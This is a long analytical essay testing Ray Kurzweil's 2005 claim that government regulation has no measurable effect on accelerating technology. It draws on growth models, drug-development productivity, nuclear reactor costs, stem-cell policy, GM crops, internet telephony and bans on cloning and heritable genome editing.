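# Ray Kurzweil's claim that government regulation will not stop accelerating technology

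## What Kurzweil's 2005 reply says

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor, computer scientist and writer on the future of technology. He worked on optical character recognition, text-to-speech and speech recognition, and later became a director of engineering at Google. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a profile of him at 76, traces his work on artificial intelligence to high school, when he built a computer and programmed it to write piano music in the style of dead composers.

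Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. By its fifteenth anniversary it had sold 255,000 copies and appeared in 17 languages, according to *celebrating*, on Writings by Ray Kurzweil. The "singularity" is a period in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life. Kurzweil expected it shortly before the middle of this century in his talk *The Singularity*, which the online magazine Edge published before the book.

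The forecast rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps build the next. In the Edge talk, he pointed out that the first computer designers drew their machines with pen on paper, while their successors use computers and finish a very complex system in days. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* presents exponential growth as a feature of every evolutionary process, with technology as a primary example. He usually measures this growth by price-performance, the capability that a fixed sum buys, such as calculations per second per $1,000.

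Kurzweil illustrated doubling in Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*. Thirty ordinary steps take you to 30, but thirty doublings take you to about a billion (2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824). So if price-performance doubles every year, $1,000 buys about a billion times as much computing after thirty years.

Kurzweil predicts that technology as a whole will keep growing like this, not that any one company, product or technique will. Computing has already moved through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with a new method taking over each time the old one reached its limit. He compares the whole to a gas, whose behavior thermodynamics predicts very well even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. By this analogy, a government that blocks one line of research affects the overall trend as little as stopping one molecule would affect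 the gas.

### The passage in chapter 9

Chapter 9 is a long series of replies to critics, and "The Criticism from the Likelihood of Government Regulation" comes near its end, just before the replies on theism and holism. Kurzweil opens it with two quotations. In the first, Leon Fuerth, who had been national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, told a 2002 conference of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, that its speakers talked as though the government were not part of their lives. Fuerth expected the whole country to debate these issues, and did not expect most Americans to sit still while an elite uploaded itself into a "cyberspace paradise." In the second, from 2003, Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, says that human life without death "would be something other than human." Kurzweil had already responded to the council's report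 *Beyond Therapy* in his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004). Neither quotation mentions a particular law, since Fuerth is making a political forecast and Kass a moral argument for mortality.

Kurzweil then considers the objection that regulation "will slow down and stop the acceleration of technology." He answers that regulation has had "no measurable effect" on the trends in the book, which "have occurred with extensive regulation in place." He writes that, short of a worldwide totalitarian state, the economic and other forces behind technical progress will only grow.

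Kurzweil says little about those forces in this passage, but he had described them in the Edge talk. He argued there that big changes arrive through thousands of small steps, each just the next generation of some company's products. A firm like Sun Microsystems could not decide that more powerful computers were too dangerous to build, he said, because it would go out of business. He also argued that there is moral pressure to continue, because billions of people suffer from disease and poverty and no society will tell cancer patients that it has cancelled the research.

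The book's examples are the American limits on funding for stem-cell research, the resistance to genetically modified crops and, later, the telephone rules that internet calls get around. Kurzweil discusses stem cells at the greatest length, and his conclusion about them is more cautious than his opening claim. He finds it "hard to say" that the restrictions have affected cell-therapy research, or biotechnology as a whole, "to a significant degree."

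After the examples, Kurzweil returns to Fuerth but answers only part of what Fuerth said. He answers the complaint about privilege by arguing that information technologies do not stay with an elite, because by the time they work well they are cheap and widespread, as cell phones were becoming in 2005. Fuerth's main point was that a voting public might refuse. Kurzweil replies, almost as a joke, that people with enhanced intelligence will win the debate over enhancement because they will be "far better debaters." But such debaters will exist only if nobody has managed to prohibit enhancement, which is the point in dispute. Kurzweil does not answer Kass directly in this section.

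The last part, "The Unbearable Slowness of Social Institutions," responds to Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, a research scientist at MIT, who argues that political arrangements that start as solutions turn into obstacles. For example, patronage politics let in people whom the landed gentry had shut out, but it created new problems. A merit-based civil service fixed those problems and eventually became a barrier to innovation. Kurzweil accepts this history but replies that institutions have always been conservative and that the law of accelerating returns has always operated among them. He adds that decentralized technology lets individuals bypass restrictions, and that people who would rather live as in the seventh century do not hold back early adopters.

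This is the same argument he makes about regulation, that the obstacle was always there and the curve rose anyway. It is a decent reply to anyone who thinks slow institutions make exponential growth impossible. It is a much weaker reply to someone who expects institutions to become stricter, because the historical curve reflects only how strict they were in the past.

### "No effect," "little effect" and "slow but not stop"

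Kurzweil states his answer twice in chapter 9, and the two versions differ. In the list of criticisms that opens the chapter, he calls the "obstructive potential of regulation" an important concern and writes that it has had "as of yet little measurable effect" on his trends. In the section on regulation, he changes "little" to "no" and drops "as of yet". The version in the list is more cautious because it allows for some effect in the past and a larger one later.

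Kurzweil does not claim in either sentence that regulation can slow technology but not stop it, though people often condense the passage to that. In both places, the words "slow down" occur only in the objection he is rebutting. In remarks printed by Partisan Review (2002), he had already rejected the idea that regulation would slow technology, at least for biology. He said of the controversies over biological technologies: "I don't think these actually are going to slow them down."

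"Slow but not stop" is still a fair reading of chapters 8 and 9 together, though it is a poor paraphrase of the sentence people attach it to. In chapter 8, on the dangers of new technologies, Kurzweil complains repeatedly about delay. He blames opposition to genetically modified food aid for worsening famine in Africa, and he objects to slow drug approval. In the chapter 9 section, he says unnecessary restrictions can add to the suffering of millions, but he calls them "temporary", which makes them delays.

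"Slow" can mean either a delay or a lower growth rate, and the doubling example shows how much the two differ. If a rule halts growth for two years and growth then resumes at its old rate, the billionfold improvement arrives in year 32 instead of year 30, and the gap stays at two years. If the rule instead stretches the doubling time from one year to two, the improvement by year 30 is only about 33,000-fold, and the billionfold improvement arrives in year 60. In this case the gap widens for as long as the rule lasts. Kurzweil's word "temporary" fits a delay, and he does not discuss a lower growth rate in the section.

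Kurzweil can consistently hold, up to a point, that regulation has no measurable effect and that it causes deaths through delay. His trends are aggregates, and a crop that reaches farmers five years late need not affect the price of computation. But that defense narrows his claim considerably, because most regulators are trying to restrict a particular product or practice, not the aggregate trend. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement, a few pages earlier in the same chapter, that drugs are "essentially an information technology" whose price-performance doubles every year like that of computers. If drugs follow that trend, years of waiting for approval should be visible in it.

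### Prediction and policy

Kurzweil's claim that regulation will not stop progress is a prediction, and it leaves open what he thinks governments should do. He is less hostile to rules than his admirers and critics tend to assume.

Kurzweil's policy view is in chapter 8, much of which answers the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had set off a debate about relinquishment, the idea that humanity should give up certain technologies. Kurzweil distinguishes fine-grained relinquishment from broad relinquishment, which gives up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He rejects the broad form because it would forfeit enormous benefits, because only a totalitarian system could enforce it, and because it would backfire. He had made the last argument briefly in his November 2001 essay *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, writing that a ban would drive the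 work underground, where it would go on "unimpeded by ethics and regulation." In the book he adds that underground work would tend toward more destructive applications, while responsible researchers would lack the tools to build defenses.

Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up particular dangerous uses or designs while allowing other work in the field to continue. Kurzweil accepts it and counts ordinary safety regulation as a form of it. He approves, for instance, of the safety and ethics guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, which he thought had worked so far. The 2001 essay likewise calls for strong ethical standards and law enforcement backed by better technology.

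When Kurzweil writes "no measurable effect" in chapter 9, he must be referring to the overall trends, because he also thinks the Asilomar guidelines worked. His point that underground research escapes regulation also matters only if regulation affects research done openly. If he meant that regulation in general has no effect, he would be contradicting his own policy.

### Stones in a stream

The most quoted image in Kurzweil's reply, stones in a stream, is older than the book and originally described ethical debates rather than regulation. The earliest version found is in his Edge talk, which Edge dates March 24, 2001, a date consistent with the age he gives there, 53. He asks whether war or ethical debate, such as the stem-cell controversy, might thwart exponential progress, and says he strongly believes not. He says the debates are "like stones in a stream" and the water runs around them,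 and that nobody has seen "any of these biological technologies held up for one week" by them.

He used the image again on April 27, 2002, when he debated the biotechnology writer Gregory Stock at a Foresight Institute gathering. His slides were published as *Arguments for a Green AND Gray Future* (2002). One is headed "The Ethical Barriers are very weak," with the stones underneath and stem cells as the example. In his remark, also from a 2002 Foresight event, Fuerth mentioned issues the speakers had "debated here today," so he may well have been responding to this debate. Two weeks later Kurzweil was on the program of a Boston University conference, which Partisan Review's *The Changing Role of Intellectuals, Artists, and Scientists in America, 1952-2002* (2002) dates to May 10 and 11. There he denied that the controversies would slow biology down and called the arguments "just stones in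 a stream."

In the 2005 book, the stones appear again with stem cells in the summary at the start of chapter 9, but they are now part of an answer about government regulation rather than ethical debate. Unlike an ethical debate, a law may have inspectors and the power to withhold money. Kurzweil does not repeat the boast about a single week in the summary or in the section on regulation, where he claims only that it is hard to say research has suffered significantly.

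Kurzweil was right to drop the claim, because by his own account it was false. In another piece for Edge, he complained that complying with medical regulations takes many years and "slows down the entire innovation process." When one patient dies in a gene-therapy trial, he wrote, all gene-therapy research "comes to a grinding halt." He probably overstated the delays in that piece and understated them in the claim he dropped. But anyone who cites him for the view that biology is never delayed by even a week is ignoring what he wrote about gene therapy.

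Even so, people still quote the one-week line, usually in a form that refers to "any biological technologies," without the words "of these." Wikiquote's page *Ray Kurzweil* credits that wording to a version of the talk in *The New Humanists*, a 2003 anthology edited by John Brockman. Quoteslyfe's *Ray Kurzweil Quotes* repeats it with no source or date.

A different version circulates in arguments about AI. Alan, in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a page on the website LifeArchitect.ai that reprints much of chapter 9, quotes Kurzweil as saying that nobody has seen "any of these… technologies" held up for a week. The ellipsis replaces one word, "biological." Alan puts the line "You can't stop the river of advances" above the quotation. That line is not in the talk and appears to splice two phrases that are, "such a river of advances" and "you can't stop ongoing development." Alan dates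 both to January 2020, but no interview from that month has turned up. Apart from the missing word, the quotation matches the Edge talk exactly, including the "of these" that the anthology dropped, so the date is almost certainly wrong by nearly nineteen years.

Without the one word, a remark about stem cells and cloning becomes a remark about technology in general, and readers of a page defending AI will take it to be about AI. Alan's table of contents has the same effect because it lists the section on regulation under "Governments will slow AI down," while Kurzweil's own heading does not mention AI. He discusses no rules for AI in the section, and apart from internet telephony, his cases of restriction come from biotechnology. He plainly believed that the law of accelerating returns covers AI, and in chapter 8 he calls intelligence "inherently impossible to control." But he was worrying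 there about what a very capable machine might do, which is not evidence about what a government can do to the companies that build one. In 2005 there were hardly any AI rules from which he could have drawn such evidence.

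## Has regulation left the growth trend unchanged?

Kurzweil cites the smoothness of his trends as evidence that regulation does not affect them. In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, a 2005 Council on Foreign Relations talk in New York, he pointed out that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002. He said the line between those points is so regular that it looks like the output of a tabletop experiment, although it combines the work of millions of people in competing companies. Wars, recessions and bankruptcies did not disrupt the trend. Growth even sped up, with the time computing took to double its price-performance falling from three years in 1900 to two in the middle of the century and one by 2005.

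Kurzweil makes the same argument about recessions. In chapter 2, he calls the Great Depression "only a minor blip" in American economic growth, and he finds no trace of the business cycle in the price-performance of computing. In chapter 9, he argues that regulation does not change the growth trends because they continued upward despite extensive regulation.

The effect of regulation is harder to see in the growth curve than the effect of a recession, because regulation mostly stays in place. A recession starts and ends, so anyone can compare the curve during it with the curve before and after. If regulation had slowed computing by the same proportion every year since 1900, the chart would still be smooth, only less steep. Because the chart shows only the growth that occurred, measuring the slowdown would also require an estimate of growth without the regulation.

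### Where regulation would enter Kurzweil's equations

In the book's appendix, Kurzweil derives exponential growth from two assumptions about V, the power of computation in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The first is that V is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W. The second is that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and doubles every (ln 2)/(c₁c₂) years.

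That doubling time is constant, but the doubling time in Kurzweil's data shrinks. He therefore adds N, the resources people devote to computing, which also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). The rate of learning now depends on both N and V, so dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution, W = W₀exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], is a double exponential, which means its growth rate also grows exponentially.

Neither version of the model has a term for regulation, so the model cannot be evidence that regulation has no effect. Regulation could still change the model's existing terms. A rule that forbids certain experiments, or makes researchers wait for approval, lowers c₂, because the same computing power yields less new knowledge per year. A limit on funding, or a rule that deters investors, lowers N.

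The size of this effect depends on the version of the model. In the simple version, halving c₂ doubles the doubling time, so the gap to the old curve keeps widening. The version with growing resources supports Kurzweil's claim better. If a rule permanently halves N but N keeps growing at its old rate, the growth rate at any date is what it would have been one resource-doubling earlier, and the lag behind the old curve never exceeds that one doubling time. For example, if resources double every five years, a permanent halving delays progress by at most five years. If the rule instead lowers c₄, the rate at which resources grow, the lag increases without limit. Kurzweil's word "temporary" therefore applies only if regulation reduces the level of resources without slowing their growth.

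His treatment of recessions has a similar gap. He writes that after each recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been otherwise, and he suggests modeling recessions as a weak cycle on top of the exponential. But without that added cycle, his equations imply that a year of lost research leaves W lower, because knowledge builds on knowledge, and that growth resumes from the lower level. In the simple version, the new curve runs parallel to the old one and never rejoins it. If technology works this way, an interruption causes a permanent delay even after the growth rate has fully recovered.

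### A delay too small to see

Suppose that a capability doubles every year and that a regulation halves the growth rate for five years. Without the regulation, the capability would have grown by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, in that time. With it, the capability doubles only every two years and grows by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Once the regulation ends, growth resumes at its old rate, but the capability reaches each later level two and a half years late. At any given time, it is about 5.7 times smaller than it would have been, a gap of about 0.75 orders of magnitude.

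The curve Kurzweil fits to his chart of computing in the appendix rises from about 10⁻⁵ calculations per second per $1,000 in 1900 to more than 10⁹ in 2000, an increase of over fourteen orders of magnitude. If you printed the chart fifteen centimeters tall, the gap would be eight millimeters. Because the gap would build up gradually over five years, and the individual machines on the chart scatter around the curve anyway, most people would draw their line straight through it.

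In chapter 8, Kurzweil estimates that each year of delay in treatments for heart disease leads to a million American deaths. By that figure, if the regulation in the example held up such treatments for two and a half years, 2.5 million people would die, even though the delay would be hardly noticeable on the chart.

The charts are decent evidence that no government imposed a severe and lasting slowdown on computing partway through the century. If a rule had halved the growth rate for twenty years, computing would have doubled ten times instead of twenty and ended up about a thousand times below the trend, which anyone would notice. The charts provide little evidence about short slowdowns, and none about whether regulation slowed growth from the start.

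*Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"*, a September 2005 post on the longevity research site Fight Aging!, raised an early version of this objection. Written by a self-described pragmatic libertarian, it doubted that growth under past regulation was sufficient evidence of future growth. It said Kurzweil seemed to treat economic incentives like gel in a packet, which flows elsewhere when squeezed. The post argued that the world does not contain a constant amount of freedom or incentive, and that people have to fight for the freedom to do research. A reader, David Canning, replied that some country would always lack the limiting rules. He may be right, but that is a separate argument about where research goes. The charts do not establish it, and it would fail if enough countries tightened their rules together.

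### The smoothest trends come from the least regulated field

Kurzweil's own chapter 8 creates a bigger problem for the claim that his trends "have occurred with extensive regulation in place." He argues there that people have been able to contain computer viruses partly because the defenders were free to respond quickly. He calls the software industry "almost completely unregulated" and says that computing may have contributed more to technological and economic progress than any other enterprise in history. In biology, by contrast, he says that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, delays new health technologies by five to ten years, and that existing rules slow innovation "at every step." He is therefore less confident about defenses against engineered biological viruses.

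This is a claim about cause and effect, and his proposals for biodefense depend on it. Sonia Arrison of the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank in California, accepted the argument in chapter 8. In a column for TechNewsWorld, she quoted the passages on FDA delay at length and concluded that regulators were failing to keep pace with technology and needed reform. Her column does not mention that the same book says regulation has no measurable effect.

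One could reasonably reply on Kurzweil's behalf that computing kept improving despite a good deal of regulation. The United States restricted exports of powerful computers and encryption, regulated the telephone network, and pursued both AT&T and IBM under the antitrust laws, so calling computing "almost completely unregulated" is an exaggeration. But these rules mostly governed who could sell what to whom. No agency required a chipmaker to prove that a faster processor was safe and effective before selling it, which is the kind of rule Kurzweil blames for the delays in medicine. Some of the antitrust law probably helped the trend, since AT&T's 1956 settlement required it to license its patents, including those on the transistor, to other companies.

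One could also reply that Kurzweil's claim has limits. In chapter 9, he restricts exponential growth to information processes and accepts that transportation has reached a plateau. But his claim still covers medicine, because he includes drugs in the yearly doubling.

Kurzweil's evidence is the price of AIDS drugs, which fell from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to around a hundred in poor countries. But this is the cost of supplying an existing drug, which is different from the cost of finding a new one.

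### New drugs per research dollar

The usual measure of that cost is the number of new drugs the FDA approves per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. Jack Scannell and colleagues charted its decline in 2012 and named it Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a later paper that Scannell co-wrote, reports that approvals per billion dollars halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall.

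The result is more awkward for Kurzweil because his trends held up well inside the same industry. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, points out that DNA sequencing, computational chemistry and other research tools became much cheaper or better over the same decades. Kurzweil told his New York audience that sequencing one base pair of DNA cost ten dollars in 1990 and two cents in 2004. Sequencing therefore became 500 times cheaper while new drugs became more expensive to find. In the terms of his appendix, computing power grew as he predicted, but c₂, the rate at which it turned into useful knowledge, fell.

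Munos (2009) analyzed the companies behind the roughly 1,200 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950 and found that their output of new drugs had stayed essentially constant. Only the cost of each drug changed, though constant output also falls far short of doubling every year.

It is much harder to say how much of this is due to regulation. The 2012 paper includes a "cautious regulator" among its four main causes, and its chart marks the tightening of FDA rules after the thalidomide disaster and the clearing of a backlog of applications in the 1990s. But the decline continued for decades on either side of those events. In his later essay, Scannell gives most weight to the success of older drugs. When a patent expires, the drug often falls to about a tenth of its former price and works as well as ever, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat something good and very cheap. Generics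 made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90 percent. Competition from them pushes companies toward diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory models poorly predict what will work in patients. Scannell thinks better predictions matter more than testing even hundreds of times as many compounds.

Regulation is partly responsible for the lost productivity, because the stock of good generics also raises the standard of evidence that a new drug must meet. Scannell adds that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as experimental material, a practice that may have been extremely productive but would horrify people today. Some of the loss therefore comes from protections that few people would want to give up.

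Faster approval would sometimes achieve little, as one of Kurzweil's own examples shows. In the New York talk, he praised a Pfizer drug, evidently torcetrapib, that blocked a single enzyme involved in heart disease. Pfizer was spending a record billion dollars on its final trials. It abandoned the drug in December 2006, after more patients died taking it than in the comparison group. The trials were slow and expensive, but the underlying problem was that the drug did not work in people as its designers expected.

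The long decline stopped around 2010. Approvals, which had run at 20 to 30 a year, have roughly doubled since, although Scannell notes that the newer drugs tend to serve fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. The more recent figures are mixed. *Report shows increased pharma innovation despite rising R&D costs* (Moran, 2025) puts the average cost of developing a drug at $2.23 billion and still rising. Deloitte calculates that the expected return on large companies' late-stage drugs rose to 7.0 percent in 2025, but a few companies with new obesity and diabetes drugs account for much of the rise, and the median was 4.0 percent. These returns depend on forecast sales, so they can rise without research becoming more efficient. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) counts 79 new substances that reached patients worldwide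 in 2025 and reports an early benefit in programs that use AI. But development times lengthened again, matching the longest of the past decade.

This evidence refutes the claim that the price-performance of drugs doubles every year, at least if the claim covers finding new drugs. It does not prove that regulation is to blame. Governments regulate drugs heavily because bodies are complicated and mistakes kill people, and drug research would be hard for the same reasons under any rules.

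### Nuclear construction costs

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared the construction costs of 349 nuclear reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and in some places and periods, notably in South Korea, they fell. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

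If the technology is not the cause of the rising cost of American nuclear plants, regulation is an obvious possible cause. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants by component, using five decades of data. "Soft" factors such as labor supervision contributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explain only part of that increase. In recent projects, labor productivity was up to thirteen times lower than the industry had expected.

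People who blame regulation can reply that a strict regulator causes extra supervision, paperwork and rework, which would all count as soft costs. The breakdown doesn't cleanly separate these from the costs of bad management, so regulation's share is probably larger than the safety requirements alone suggest. But nobody has shown that it is most of the total. The Korean record also makes it hard to blame regulation as such, since South Korea regulates its reactors too.

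Kurzweil could set reactors aside because they are not an information technology. But in chapter 9 he predicts that nanotechnology will turn energy into one, with price-performance that doubles every year, like that of computers. Energy would still have safety regulators, so the smooth growth of computing, which is lightly regulated, is a poor guide to how energy would then develop.

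## Does research find a way around restrictions?

Kurzweil's other main argument, which does not depend on growth curves, is that when a government restricts one kind of research, scientists reach the same goal some other way. In chapter 9, he writes that the fight over embryonic stem cells has "served only to accelerate other ways of accomplishing the same goal." He had used nearly the same words on his 2002 slide about stones in a stream.

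When a law or funding rule blocks one way to get something people want, money and scientists move to a different technique, funder or country. This works only if the substitute does the job, some place permits it, and the payoff is worth the trouble of moving. Even then, the move delays the research, because somebody has to raise new money, build a new laboratory or learn the new technique.

### The American limits on stem-cell funding

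Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell, so doctors hope to use them to replace damaged tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Obtaining them destroys an embryo, and on August 9, 2001, President Bush announced that federal money would pay only for research on cell lines that already existed. The policy lasted until March 2009.

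President Bush's 2001 restriction on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research was mild. It outlawed nothing, left private donors and the states free to pay for new cell lines, and gave the field its first federal money. But Kurzweil complained in Edge that only a small fraction of the 60 promised lines had turned out to be available.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect on American research. Because other countries were catching up with the United States in many sciences anyway, the study compared human embryonic stem cell research with a similar field that the policy did not affect: RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. Both fields had a major American breakthrough in 1998, and laboratories could not easily switch between them. The study counted how many papers American and foreign scientists published each year that cited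 any of 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells or 51 on RNA interference. If Americans fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

American output was about 59 percent below the level expected from foreign research and the pattern in RNA interference in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the last year of the data, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although that does not prove it had closed. Scientists at the 25 top-ranked universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no effect after that.

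The estimate has some weaknesses. American output was already down 51 percent in 2001, although Bush did not announce the policy until August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty may have discouraged scientists, who had reason to expect less support once Bush won the 2000 election. The study also compares Americans with foreigners, so extra work abroad widens the gap just as lost work at home does.

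The recovery looks a lot like the detour Kurzweil described. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept its embryonic stem cell work physically separate from anything federally funded, and several professors ran a second laboratory to do this. Universities that depended more on federal grants had a harder time.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published through 2010. The American share of these papers was 34 percent, the same as in RNA interference and slightly higher than in other stem-cell research.

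The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a deep slump in 2002 and 2003 barely affects a total for the whole period. Short delays are hard to see in Kurzweil's charts for much the same reason.

Vakili and colleagues also looked at ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, where law or custom constrained the research itself rather than one source of money. Scientists in these countries produced only 11 percent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of those on other stem cells and 25 percent of those on RNA interference. Israel and Singapore, which had permissive rules, each produced about four times their usual share of human embryonic stem-cell papers. In this field, Americans worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as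 often as with colleagues in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

In Kurzweil's simplest model, lost research causes a permanent delay. American stem-cell science seems to have done better than that, probably because foreign laboratories kept working and Americans could build on their results. If every country had adopted the same restriction, Americans would have had no foreign results to build on.

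Kurzweil's example of a new funder is California, where voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research in November 2004. The money came too late to start the recovery in American output. Lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007, and Furman and colleagues point out that little state funding had arrived anywhere when the recovery began. State funding mattered more later. Vakili and colleagues found that after about 2007, publications rose sharply in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California is still an odd example of government's weakness, because the state government paid for research that the federal government would not fund.

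### Reprogrammed cells

Shinya Yamanaka found the best-known way to avoid using embryos. In 2006, his laboratory at Kyoto University reported that four genes could turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. In 2007, it did the same with human skin cells, as did Thomson's team in Wisconsin. Yamanaka called these cells induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells, and shared a Nobel Prize for them in 2012.

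In his Edge piece, Kurzweil had called for a "crash program" to make replacement tissue from patients' own skin cells. He was right that scientists could start from skin, though he had in mind turning it into heart or pancreas cells without the embryonic stage in between.

American restrictions probably did not prompt Yamanaka's work. In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency*, Yamanaka (2012) explains that he chose his goal when he was starting his first laboratory, in Nara. He arrived there in December 1999, twenty months before Bush's announcement. Famous laboratories were already trying to turn embryonic stem cells into heart and nerve cells, and his was too small and new to compete, so he decided to do the opposite and make stem cells out of ordinary cells.

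Japanese restrictions are a more plausible cause. Yamanaka says scientists in Japan were not allowed to use human embryonic stem cells at the time, and he calls the field "a distant and forbidden world." According to *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics*, Japan issued guidelines in September 2001 that permitted the research with restrictions. But the paperwork could take a year. In 2008, Yamanaka said in Scientific American's *Turning Back the Cellular Clock* that he had never entered a room ten meters below his office, because it held the country's only human embryonic stem cells and he had no permit.

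He had other motives too. Seeing early embryos under a microscope in a friend's fertility lab had moved him, though he did not oppose using them to save patients. He also wanted to prevent patients' immune systems from rejecting transplanted cells, a good reason to do the work under any rules. The restrictions were at most one reason among several, and they are hard to separate from the moral unease that produced them.

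Yamanaka's work also depended on embryonic stem cells at nearly every step. His group searched databases for genes that were active in mouse embryonic stem cells but not in ordinary tissue, and by 2004 it had 24 candidates. Kazutoshi Takahashi, in Yamanaka's laboratory, added all 24 genes at once to mouse cells, and a few colonies resembling embryonic stem cells grew. He then left out one gene at a time to find the four that mattered.

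To repeat this in humans, the group had to know how to grow such cells and what they should look like, and Thomson's work had shown both. Going from mouse to human had taken 17 years with embryonic stem cells but took only one with iPS cells. Without the earlier research on human embryos, Yamanaka says, "we could have never generated human iPS cells." The Scientist's *Embryonic stem cells still gold standard* reports that he made the same point soon after the discovery. NYSCF's *The Stem Cell Wars Are Not Over* quotes a letter he signed, which argued that the new cells did not remove the need for embryonic ones.

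A worldwide ban in 1998 would therefore have delayed the alternative as well. But Thomson had isolated the cells with private money, because Congress had already barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. His way around that restriction made the later alternative possible. This supports Kurzweil, but only because no government had closed the field completely.

### Modified crops and internet calls

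Kurzweil's other examples have held up less well. He wrote that most American crops were already genetically modified, that Asian nations were "aggressively adopting" the technology to feed their large populations, and that even Europe was beginning to approve modified foods.

The worldwide growth of genetically modified crops supports Kurzweil's claim. Farmers planted about 90 million hectares of them in 2005, according to the industry-backed group ISAAA, and about 210 million in 2024, according to the consultancy AgbioInvestor. But most of that land is in the Americas, and nearly all of it grows soybeans, maize, cotton or canola.

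In Asia, the main success among genetically modified crops was cotton, which is not a food crop. For two decades after Kurzweil wrote, it was the only modified crop that Indian farmers could legally plant. India's government blocked a pest-resistant eggplant in 2010, after its own regulators had cleared it. Bangladesh approved the eggplant in 2013 and farmers there grow it, but that did not help farmers in India.

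In Europe, Kurzweil was right about approvals of genetically modified crops but not about farming them. The European Union allows imports of dozens of these crops, mostly for animal feed. European farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain. When a 2015 law let member states opt out of growing such crops, more than half did.

Gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes, looked like a way around the European rules until the EU's highest court decided in 2018 that the rules covered it. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to change the law to exempt many plants made with these "new genomic techniques," which would open the European market to them.

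Golden Rice is a harder case for Kurzweil. Scientists described it in 2000 as a way to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. Some of the delay that followed was technical, since the first version contained too little of the nutrient and a later one yielded poorly. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Its developers had promised it to poor farmers without royalties, so no company stood to profit much from fighting for it.

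Kurzweil's last example is internet telephony, which he said was bypassing "the entire thicket of communications regulations." But in May 2005, a few months before the book came out, the US Federal Communications Commission ordered internet phone companies to provide emergency calling. By the end of 2007, it had also made them follow the rules on wiretapping, customer privacy, disability access and keeping a number when changing companies. They also had to pay into the fund that subsidizes telephone service in rural and poor areas.

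These rules mainly covered services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, so most of them didn't apply to calls between two computers. Callers also avoided the high price of long-distance calls, which was probably what they cared about most. But Kurzweil was wrong that the new technology avoided all regulation, because regulators can extend rules to the technology people switch to.

### Cloning and heritable genome editing

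Some restraints have lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and nobody has since produced a verified human clone. Japan banned human cloning in 2000, and dozens of other countries have banned reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have their own.

Technical difficulty partly explains why scientists have not rushed to clone people. Yamanaka notes that the method used for Dolly was extremely inefficient and hard to apply to primates. But Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, and still no rush followed.

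Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used its spending bills since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications involving heritable genome editing.

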